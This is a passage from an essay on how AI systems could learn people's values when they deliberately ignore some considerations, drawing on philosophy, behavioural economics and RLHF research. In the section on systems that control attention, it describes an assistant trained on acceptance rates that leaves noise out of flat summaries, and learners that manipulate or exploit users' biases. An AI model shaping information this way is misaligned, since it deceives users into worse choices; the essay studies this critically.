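They tried this with 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or the weapons the January 6 rioters used. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 links, and the judgments formed only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented. When participants saw their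 own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values informed by relevant experience would rank highly without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among the 60 interviews with participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgments came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

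These results are good evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that it finds the values they live by. GPT-4 conducts the interview, writes the card, and writes each story so that the change looks like a gain in wisdom. Participants may agree partly because the stories are well written, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that more work is needed to learn how much a convincing story can sway people. A useful check would be to write an equally convincing story about the opposite change and see how many participants agree with both. Participants were also describing what a chatbot should consider when it advises a stranger, which may differ from what they consider in their own lives.

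The method's cards also leave out what a person has decided to ignore, because they list only what the person attends to. If the tenant's card mentions light, neighbours and room for friends but not noise, an assistant would have to ask whether the tenant ruled noise out or it never came up.

There is little evidence so far about how well a model trained this way behaves. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024, is a small language model that marks which considerations each part of its answer attends to. But its training conversations were synthetic, and no paper accompanies it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes this whole family of approaches as "still mostly theoretical", and lists as an open question whether attentional policies collected from users can reliably guide an AI agent in ways those users would endorse.

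### Considerations that a person sets aside

Philosophers have other grounds for thinking that a person can reason well while leaving out something true and relevant. Joseph Raz introduced the idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that, on Raz's view, some obligations combine an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason that protects that ordinary reason.

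In one of Raz's examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will base decisions about his son's education only on what is good for the son. If he sends the boy to a private school, he won't be able to leave his job to write the book he longs to write. Colin may think about the book as much as he likes, as long as it doesn't influence his decision, so his attention weight on it should be zero.

A learner that aims at full-attention preferences would count Colin's wish to write the book. It could also count the promise, perhaps as equivalent to 20,000 euros, and might then correctly recommend the private school. But if the wish grew strong enough, it would outweigh the promise and the recommendation would change. Colin's own decision doesn't depend on how badly he wants to write the book. Making a consideration stronger and seeing whether the choice ever changes may therefore show whether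 a person excludes it or merely finds it outweighed.

Someone who excludes some reasons from a decision may still have others that change it. Heuer points out that someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may have to break the promise if an elderly relative urgently needs help. A learner therefore also needs to know which reasons an exclusion covers. The tenant who ignores traffic may not have meant to ignore a nightclub under the bedroom. The philosopher Noam Gur doubts that it is ever reasonable to exclude a valid reason completely. If he is right, the tenant's policy should be a strong presumption against counting noise, which extreme noise could overcome.

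Raz also describes Ann, who hears about an investment late in the evening and has to decide that night. She is too tired to trust her judgment, so she turns it down without considering its merits. Like the tenant who panics at viewings, Ann excludes the merits because she would judge them badly, so she would lose nothing by letting a rested and trustworthy friend decide. But Colin would break his promise if he let a friend weigh the book for him.

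For Raz, the book is still a good reason for Colin to choose a cheaper school, even though he must not act on it. John McDowell made a stronger claim in 1978. He argued that when a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, some considerations that would normally be reasons are silenced, meaning they are no reason at all in that situation. Suppose a newspaper offers a virtuous nurse 5,000 euros for details of a patient's illness. The nurse likes money as much as anyone, but sees the 5,000 euros as no reason to reveal the details, rather than as a benefit outweighed by the patient's privacy.

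A full-attention learner that counted the money as a reason to sell would give the right advice at 5,000 euros, but it would probably recommend selling at some higher price. It would also be wrong to conclude that the nurse lost something by refusing. Colin did give up something he had reason to want, so he might welcome help finding other time to write, but the nurse has nothing to be compensated for. McDowell's claim is harder to believe when a person stands to lose a great deal, since a firefighter who enters a burning building surely still has a reason to stay alive.

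Bernard Williams was concerned with the deliberation itself. In his example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams thought the man would have "one thought too many" if his motive were that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. A full-attention learner would treat permissibility as one more relevant consideration. It might still conclude that the man should save his wife, but it would be mistaken in thinking that he should have weighed the question first. Similarly, an assistant might recommend visiting a friend in hospital because the visit scored higher than other uses of the afternoon. The recommendation is fine, but the friend might be hurt to learn how the visit came about.

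Still, the man could ask himself at another time whether people may put their families first. Williams objects only to asking during the rescue, so his objection doesn't exempt anyone's policies from examination.

### When attention itself hurts

People also ignore things because attending to them is unpleasant. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) uses the term "attention-based utility" for the idea that attending to something can itself be pleasant or unpleasant, apart from anything people learn or do as a result. For instance, people know they will die, but this mostly hurts when they think about it.

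Some of the evidence comes from investors, who log into their accounts more often when the market is up. Sicherman and colleagues found the same pattern at weekends, when the market is closed and, according to Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, logging in brings no new information, so avoiding bad news may not explain it. Another study found that investors were more likely to log in when the stock they had bought most recently was doing well, even after allowing for the rest of their portfolio. They must already have had some idea of how the stock was doing, so they were probably looking for pleasure more than for news.

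Loewenstein and Wojtowicz also cite Bolte and Raymond's work on how the pleasure or pain of thinking about a topic affects how much people learn about it. For example, people may plan their holidays in too much detail and neglect their living wills. In the rational inattention models described earlier, attention always has a positive cost, so they can't explain why someone would keep thinking about a holiday after finishing the useful planning.

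Someone who avoids a painful thought differs from the tenant who would have paid 120 euros to keep believing that their street was quiet. *Willful Inattention* distinguishes willful ignorance, an attempt to avoid an unwanted change in beliefs, from willful inattention, an attempt to avoid the feelings that come with focusing on something, which the person may already know. Golman and Loewenstein similarly assume that information affects what people focus on as well as what they know, which explains how being told something one already knew can hurt.

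The distinction matters once an assistant can do the thinking. Suppose two tenants with heart conditions would each gain 300 euros by considering how far the flats are from a clinic. The first isn't troubled by the subject, but would need 550 euros' worth of effort to compare routes and opening hours. The second would need only 150 euros' worth of effort, but is so frightened by the subject that dwelling on it would cause a further 400 euros' worth of distress. Each would end up 250 euros worse off by making the comparison themselves, so both leave the clinic out of their decision. An assistant can make the comparison for 1 euro.

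| | Tenant who finds it laborious (euros) | Tenant who finds it frightening (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant makes the comparison | −250 | −250 |
| Assistant compares and explains the result | 299 | −101 |
| Assistant compares and acts without raising the subject | 299 | 299 |

The assistant removes nearly all the effort for both tenants, but if it explains its recommendation, the frightened tenant still suffers the 400 euros' worth of distress. The assistant couldn't have foreseen this from the tenants' earlier choices, because they behaved identically.

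Acting without raising the subject works here because the frightened tenant already knows about their heart, so they learn nothing from a flat near the clinic. It wouldn't work if they could see the clinic from every window, because the view would keep reminding them of their heart.

The frightened tenant and the one who refuses to arrange their life around noise both give something important a weight of zero, but the frightened tenant does want to live near the clinic. They just don't want to think about it, and would probably be grateful to someone who arranged it tactfully. The assistant therefore has to learn how much the clinic matters to them and, separately, how much they mind thinking about it. Asking about the clinic directly would cause the distress they are trying to avoid. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz make a similar point about gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. The pictures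 mostly remind smokers of what they already know, so if they reduce smoking, they do so by making smokers feel worse.

People who avoid a painful subject may not be better off facing it. Pagel models an investor who often ignores their portfolio to avoid painful news and would like to commit to looking even less often, because looking less would curb their overspending. But avoidance can do serious harm. Someone who can't bear to think about a living will may leave their family to guess what treatment they would have wanted.

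### Telling a policy from avoidance or prejudice

The main objection to respecting people's policies is that anyone who would rather not think about something can claim to have a policy. A smoker who is afraid of cancer may say they don't live by statistics. A landlord who won't read references from applicants with foreign names may say he goes by his impression of people. A learner that protected every policy people described would protect these too.

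Edelman's questions can expose some avoidance, since the tenant who dreads thinking about their heart would gladly let a clone do it. But the questions can't expose prejudice, because they only distinguish constitutive policies from instrumental ones, and a prejudice can be constitutive. The landlord may believe that choosing "the right sort of people" is part of keeping a respectable house, and would never leave that choice to a clone.

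Another test is whether the person sticks to the policy when it doesn't suit them. Investors who look at their accounts only on good days don't have a policy of ignoring the market. If the tenant who "doesn't consider noise" complains about lorries whenever they already dislike a flat, we should doubt that they have such a policy. This test also fails in the landlord's case if he never reads those references, whether they are likely to be good or bad.

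The most natural test is to describe the policy to the person and ask whether they endorse it. The tenant with the photographs would probably disown a weight of 0.4 once someone pointed it out. But people can only confirm that they ignored something if they know that they did. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that they often do know. Participants made 100 choices between hypothetical rental homes that differed in nine attributes, including nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, though only 0.57 in a similar study with films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but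 without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants' reports were also more accurate than those of observers who had seen every choice.

A tenant can therefore probably tell an assistant that noise hardly affected their choice, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would know why. If they say "I was going by the light", they may be describing a deliberate policy, or they may be finding a reason afterwards for the photographs' effect on them.

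Whether someone endorses a policy can also depend on how it is described. The landlord may endorse going by his impression of people but not throwing away references from people with foreign names, although both descriptions of what he does are accurate. An assistant could give him both. If he endorses the policy only under the flattering description, the assistant has good grounds to doubt that it reflects his values. If he endorses it under both, he has passed the test but is still prejudiced. His endorsement then shows that the policy reflects his values, but it doesn't justify the policy to the applicants he turned away.

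The test works badly for painful subjects too. To ask the frightened tenant whether they endorse not thinking about their heart, the assistant has to bring up their heart, and they may say yes just to end the conversation. It could instead ask whether there are any subjects they would like it to handle without discussion. This hurts less, but then the tenant approves a general arrangement without considering what it covers. Asking the nurse, even politely, whether she still wants to ignore the newspaper's money treats her price as something to discuss. She may refuse to answer, and an assistant could easily mistake that for evasion.

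Asking other people, as in the moral graph method, could expose a private excuse the person has never examined. But if most participants share a prejudice, they will judge it wise. Klingefjord and colleagues say their evidence that the method resists ideology applies to well-meaning participants, and that they have yet to deal with malicious ones.

The tests are most reliable for someone like the tenant who doesn't want to arrange their life around small discomforts. This tenant can talk calmly about the lorries, keeps to the policy when a quiet flat comes up at a good price, and is the only one who loses sleep. If a partner or child will also sleep there, the tenant's endorsement is not enough.

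## How a value learner could choose its target under uncertainty

A value learner may have to act before anyone knows why a person gave some consideration little weight. Employers who run pension schemes face a similar problem. Many employees keep the default contribution rate their employer sets, even when another rate seems to suit them much better. They may be sensibly avoiding a tedious form, or they may never have thought about the rate.

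Goldin and Reck (2022), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, work out what an employer should do without knowing which explanation is right. In their model, an employee behaves as if leaving the default cost an amount γ, so they leave only when their favourite rate beats the default by more than γ. They actually lose π · γ by leaving, where π is the share of the apparent cost that is real, from 0 to 1. π is 1 if the form is as unpleasant as their behaviour suggests, and 0 if they forgot about it. Economists can estimate γ from what employees choose, but not π.

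The employer can set a default that suits most people, or it can make everybody choose. In a 2017 working version of their paper, Goldin and Reck estimated that making everybody choose was best only if less than 6% to 9% of the apparent cost was real, or about $120 to $180 for the median employee. Their 2020 estimate of this threshold was 8%, or about $160. Above the threshold, the best policy was a default of 6% of earnings, which was the highest contribution rate the employer matched and the default that the fewest people left.

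The threshold is a small share of a large amount. Employees at this firm behaved as if leaving the default cost them $2,028 on average, about 5% of the $40,000 median salary.

### Why the best policy jumps

As π falls, the best default jumps rather than moving gradually, because a default between the two extremes has the drawbacks of both. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with a simulated population whose ideal rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A person who ends up x units from their ideal loses 0.25x², and everyone behaves as if leaving the default meant a loss of 1. They therefore accept any default within two units of their ideal. The table gives the average loss, compared with giving everyone their ideal rate for free.

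| Default | None of the apparent cost is real | 20% is real | All of it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the average ideal | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Two units away | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Three units away | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| So bad that everybody leaves | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

About 95% of people stay with the central default, so whether the cost of leaving is real hardly matters there. If the employer moves the default two units away, half of them leave and incur whatever part of the cost is real, while the other half keep a rate that suits them badly. The two extremes are equally good when slightly less than 20% of the cost is real, and every policy between them is then worse. A small change in π can therefore move the best policy from one extreme to the other.

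The extremes also differ in how badly they can turn out. At the firm in the study, the 6% default cost the median earner between $160 and $200 a year whatever π was, while making everybody choose cost between nothing and $1,760, depending on π. Goldin and Reck suspect that making everybody choose is best there. An employee on $19 an hour would have to spend more than eight hours on the decision for its real cost to exceed $162, and the form usually takes less than one. But an employer who considered every value of π equally likely would expect to lose 2.3% of earnings by making people choose and only 0.4% with the default, so an employer can have good reason to avoid making people choose even while thinking it is probably best.

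More research on why people stay with defaults would help, but only partly. In health insurance studies that Goldin and Reck cite, the apparent cost of switching plans fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once economists accounted for inattention. But this drop doesn't show whether attending to the choice would have been a real burden for the people who didn't.

### The same calculation for the flat

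The tenant's assistant is in much the same position as the employer. It knows that B costs 1,000 euros more and that B's quiet is worth 1,500 euros to the tenant if they count it, but it doesn't know why they passed over B last time. If they hadn't checked the noise or the photographs distracted them, choosing B makes them 500 euros better off in either case, so the assistant doesn't need to find out which happened. If they have a settled policy of ignoring noise, B costs them an extra 1,000 euros and gives them nothing they have agreed to count.

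Let p be the probability that the tenant has such a policy. The expected gain from choosing B instead of A is then

(1 − p) · 500 − p · 1,000 = 500 − 1,500p

This is zero when p is one third, so the assistant should choose B if it thinks a policy is less likely than that, and A if more likely. The threshold depends on the price. If B cost only 300 euros more, the assistant should choose B unless it was at least 80% sure of the policy.

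The assistant can also ask the tenant. Suppose the question costs the tenant 50 euros' worth of time and irritation, and that they answer it correctly. If p is 20%, the options compare as follows.

| Action | Gain if the tenant counts quiet (euros) | Gain if the tenant has a policy (euros) | Expected gain (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 500 | −1,000 | 200 |
| Ask, then choose | 450 | −50 | 350 |

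Asking is the best option whenever p is between 5% and 90%, so the assistant doesn't need a precise figure. It can't get one from the tenant's choices, so it would have to estimate p from what the tenant has said or from how often similar people turn out to have such policies, or else guess.

The cost of asking raises the same ambiguity as pensions did. Suppose the tenant ignores the assistant's messages so consistently that they seem to find answering one as bad as losing 800 euros. With p at 20%, asking beats choosing B only if its real cost is below 200 euros. So if less than a quarter of the apparent cost is real, the assistant should ask, but it can't learn that share from the unanswered messages.

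This calculation also weighs a gain under one view of the tenant's welfare against a loss under another, which assumes that a euro is worth the same under both. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, study this problem by treating conflicting views of one person's welfare much as economists treat the interests of different people. They consider a planner who assigns a probability to each view and takes the weighted average, as in the calculation above. They also consider a planner who finds a range of probabilities plausible and judges each option by its average under the probabilities least favourable to that option.

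If the assistant thinks p could be anything from 10% to 40%, the cautious rule still favours asking. Compared with a noisy flat at B's rent, A is worth 1,000 euros to the tenant in either case, while B is worth 1,500 or nothing. At 40%, the least favourable probability, asking is worth 1,250 euros, A 1,000 and B 900.

The rule is less helpful if any probability seems plausible. It then chooses A, because A guarantees 1,000 euros and asking guarantees only 950. But if the baseline is a quiet flat at B's rent, B is worth zero in either case, while A is worth 1,000 to a tenant with a policy and −500 to one without. The same cautious rule now chooses B. The weighted average puts B ahead by 200 euros from either baseline. Naik and Reck explain that such comparisons need a baseline in which the person is equally well off on every view. It is hard to say whether that baseline is a noisy flat or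 a quiet one. Their formal model also sets aside cases where people overlook some of their options, although they suggest it could be extended to include them.

### What a question does to the answer

The figure of 350 euros for asking assumes that the tenant answers correctly. Goldin and Reck first make a similar assumption about employees, then relax it. If employees save too little even when they choose for themselves, the case for making them choose is much weaker. In the model, making them choose can no longer be the best policy once they fall about 7% short of the saving that would be best for them, even if none of the apparent cost of leaving the default is real.

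A question about noise can distort the answer because it makes the tenant think about noise, much as Conlon's reminders drew attention to coins or boxes. A tenant who long ago decided not to count noise may say that they would like somewhere quiet, because lorries suddenly seem important. A tenant who is still looking at photographs of flat A may say that noise doesn't bother them. Suppose 30% of tenants with a policy and 25% of the others give the wrong answer. The expected value of asking falls to

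350 − (0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000) − (0.8 × 0.25 × 500) = 190 euros

This is slightly less than the 200 euros from choosing B without asking. So a question can do more harm than good even when the errors are uncommon, and the assistant can't tell from a confident answer that it has avoided them.

Wording can reduce the problem. "Would you pay 1,000 euros more for a quiet flat?" mentions both sides of the trade, whereas "Is it important to you to sleep well?" is hard to answer with no. The assistant could instead ask whether the tenant has decided to ignore anything. This question doesn't mention noise, so it is less likely to create a concern about it, but the tenant may forget to bring up a policy they adopted years ago. Describing the policy and asking whether they endorse it would remind them, but it would also make them think about noise.

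Asking the tenant in two ways on different days would at least show whether the answer depends on the wording. If it does, the assistant still won't know which answer was right, but it will have learned that quiet has no single obvious value for this tenant, so it should be more willing to show them both flats and let them decide.

### When the system controls attention

The wording matters more when the assistant gains from a particular answer. Suppose developers train it to make recommendations that tenants accept. Acceptance seems a natural measure of how well it serves attended preferences. The assistant also writes the summaries of the flats, so it largely decides how much attention the tenant pays to noise.

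If the summary leaves out the noise, A looks 1,000 euros better than B. If the summary makes the noise impossible to overlook, B looks 500 euros better than A. If acceptance follows the usual logit formula, with 500 euros as the unit, about 88% of tenants accept A when they don't hear about the noise, and about 73% accept B when they do. Training for acceptance therefore favours leaving out the noise and recommending A, although a tenant who values quiet ends up 500 euros worse off than with B. A developer who tests several formats and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate will get the same result without intending it.

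By the standard of attended preferences, nothing has gone wrong, because the assistant recommended what the tenant preferred given what the tenant had in mind. Anyone who objects has to appeal to something beyond that standard, such as what the tenant would have chosen from a fuller summary.

Aiming at full-attention preferences removes part of the incentive, because a different summary no longer changes the target. But the assistant still has to estimate those preferences from what the tenant says and does, and it can influence both. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) cites earlier work showing that an algorithm that learns its objective while pursuing it can have an incentive to manipulate the learning process. For example, the assistant might ask about noise only in ways that lead the tenant to state preferences it can easily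 satisfy. Scoring the assistant on choices tenants make from summaries someone else wrote, or on how satisfied they are a year later, would be safer.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. A company that runs an online platform can make the same mistake if it judges users' happiness by how long they stay, even if its only aim is to make them happy.

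In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and looks at a series of posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability q that the forward-looking side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to the user. But after each item there is also a probability h that the impulsive side moves on to the next one before the forward-looking side can intervene. The average number of items in a session is then

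1/(1 − q) + h/(1 − h)

The first part is how many items the user wants, and the second is how many more they look at anyway. In the table, the user wants five items on average. Each wanted item leaves them better off by 1 than doing something else would, and each extra item leaves them worse off by 1.

| Probability that impulse takes over (h) | Average items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
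| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the user would look at 14 items and end up worse off by 4, so the forward-looking side doesn't open the app. If a platform made its content steadily more compulsive, sessions would get longer and longer until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

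Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If better content made the user want nine items, and impulse played no part, the average session would also be nine items long, but the net benefit would be 9 instead of 1. The platform can't tell these cases apart by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest combining a model of the user's internal conflict with even a small amount of other data to learn which content is like crisps and which is like salad.

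An impulse to keep scrolling poses a similar problem for a learner to a low attention weight, though the two are not quite the same. Kleinberg and colleagues also choose a target openly, treating the forward-looking side's preferences as the person's actual ones. Few people would disagree with that choice for a user who keeps scrolling past the point of enjoyment, but it would be harder to justify for someone whose forward-looking side plans every evening and who is glad, on the whole, that they sometimes lose track of time.

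### Improving the labels

Developers whose systems learn from human raters could first try to get better labels. Xing would do this with tools that raise raters' attention where it matters, and argues that choosing more informative pairs for them to compare can't replace such tools. The target is what Xing calls deliberative reward, which corresponds to nearly full attention.

Xing measured some of the relevant quantities but didn't test a tool. In the experiment with tilted bars, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it. One extra level of quality was associated with about the same increase, on a scale where two bars could differ by up to three levels. If looking longer causes even part of this increase, a tool that keeps a rater's eyes on one answer could favour that answer whether or not it is better.

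In Xing's formula, η + βΔ, a good tool raises the attention multiplier β, while a bad one may only add to the default η. Suppose the true difference Δ is 1 and β is 0.1, so that only 52% of raters pick the better answer. A tool that raises β to 1 brings this to 73%. A tool that instead adds 1 to η in favour of the answer it highlights brings it to 75% when it highlights the better answer, but when it highlights the worse one, 71% of raters pick that. Developers who tested both tools only on cases where the advice was right would therefore prefer the bad one. They should also include some cases where the highlighted passage is harmless, and check whether raters resist the suggestion.

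Another approach is to discard labels from people who weren't paying attention. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from ordinary users who compare two answers in a chat, using a statistical model to estimate each user's attentiveness and filter out casual feedback. It also suggests estimating attentiveness for each comparison, since users may read long and detailed answers less carefully. That would probably make the remaining labels more accurate. But subtle errors are easy to miss in long answers, so the filter could remove much of the evidence about the comparisons that Xing worries about. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort their labels. If many raters work under the same conditions, the distortions might not cancel out.

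Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the doubtful labels but give them less influence. Instead of using one β for all labels, they ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a particular label reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which a label loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With t at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a label with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. When the reward model still scores both answers equally, each label pulls the scores apart with a force proportional to its β. One trusted label can therefore outweigh three suspect ones.

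Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases. In a well-known example, people read that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. They simulated the labels rather than collecting them from people, with three out of four favouring the biased answer. On the larger of their two datasets, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β.

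The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. The judge also got some types of bias backwards, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type to find out when to reverse its scores, which required someone to decide in advance what counted as a biased answer.

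The target is what a person would prefer without the bias. This is precise for the questions about Linda, which have a correct answer, but not for the choice between flats, which has none. A judge might well consider it a bias to ignore noise worth 1,500 euros, and would then give little weight to the choices of a tenant with a settled policy. Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This limit is sensible, but it excludes most questions about how much something should matter to someone.

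The method might not help much in the example of the tenant and the photographs either. If every listing has equally striking photographs and the tenant always picks the cheaper flat, every label is evidence that quiet doesn't matter. Giving the labels less weight makes the learner less sure of this, which is an improvement, but none of them is evidence that quiet does matter.

### Learning preferences labelled as preferences

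To correct for a bias, a system first has to learn about it, and it could also use that knowledge to exploit the bias. An assistant that knows photographs reduce the tenant's attention to quiet can allow for this in its estimates, but it can also choose photographs that will have this effect. Gorman and Armstrong therefore argue that systems should learn people's values directly, labelled as values, instead of learning their biases and using them to infer values from behaviour.

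They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day out of 1,000. Every video has five features that relate to what the user enjoys, such as its genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit is 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with doing something else, so the tricks affect what they watch but add nothing to their enjoyment.

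Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew everything about the user and tried to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time and left the user with an average benefit of about −2.4. One that chose whatever the user would like best got only 46% of its videos watched, with an average benefit of about +3. Among the recommenders that tried to get videos watched, the one that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm. But it gradually learned the user's weaknesses from what they watched, and its recommendations got worse for them.

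The simulation supports teaching a system about preferences first if it might have the wrong goal, but gives less support to withholding information about biases from a system with the right goal. The recommenders that scored −2.4 and +3 could have known exactly the same things about the user and differed only in their goals. The result also follows partly from the assumption that tricks are worthless to the user, although some people enjoy cliffhangers.

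The target here is a person's values with the irrationalities removed, so someone has to label each tendency as a bias or a preference. Gorman and Armstrong accept that this takes normative assumptions, some of them about how to settle conflicts within a person, such as whether moral values come before matters of taste. They add that people are often unaware of making such assumptions, and that writing them all by hand would be prohibitively complex. In the tenant's case, the assistant overrides the policy if a developer labels "ignores noise" a bias, and preserves the effect of the photographs if the developer labels it a preference. Neither label can be right for every tenant, so the assistant would still need the probability p and the option of asking.

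### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system's final target should be normative standards suited to its social role, rather than anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. A system for a narrow task would follow criteria specific to it, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Learning a reward function could still be useful in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another, as the tenant does in putting a price on quiet.

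People already rely on such standards. A good estate agent mentions the road even if the client hasn't asked about it, and doesn't schedule every viewing for Sunday morning. The agent can follow these rules without knowing exactly how much the client values quiet. An assistant could similarly be required to present all flats in the same format, report noise above a certain level, and follow any policy the tenant has stated. It would then break a rule if it left out the noise to get its recommendation accepted, even if the tenant was satisfied at the time. An auditor could check for this by reading the summaries, without having to work out anyone's true preferences.

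Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for this on conceptual grounds and report no experiment. One could compare tenants whose assistant follows such rules with tenants whose assistant maximises acceptance by asking both groups a year later whether they would sign the same lease again. Until someone runs this comparison, the case for role norms rests mostly on how well they work for human professions, where clients can usually change agents and complain to a regulator.

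People also have to negotiate the rules. Landlords have a stake in a lettings assistant too, and those with flats on busy roads would probably resist a rule about reporting noise. The negotiators will also give most weight to whatever they have in mind at the time. After a newspaper story about mould, they might agree on detailed rules for damp and forget about noise.

Norms also don't remove the need to estimate what the tenant wants. If the tenant has stated no policy and tells the assistant to go ahead and sign, an assistant following a rule such as "act as a good assistant would" still has to choose between A and B, with the same one-in-three threshold. The rules can require it to ask first when p is between 5% and 90%, and to say afterwards what it assumed, but they can't make the question neutral.
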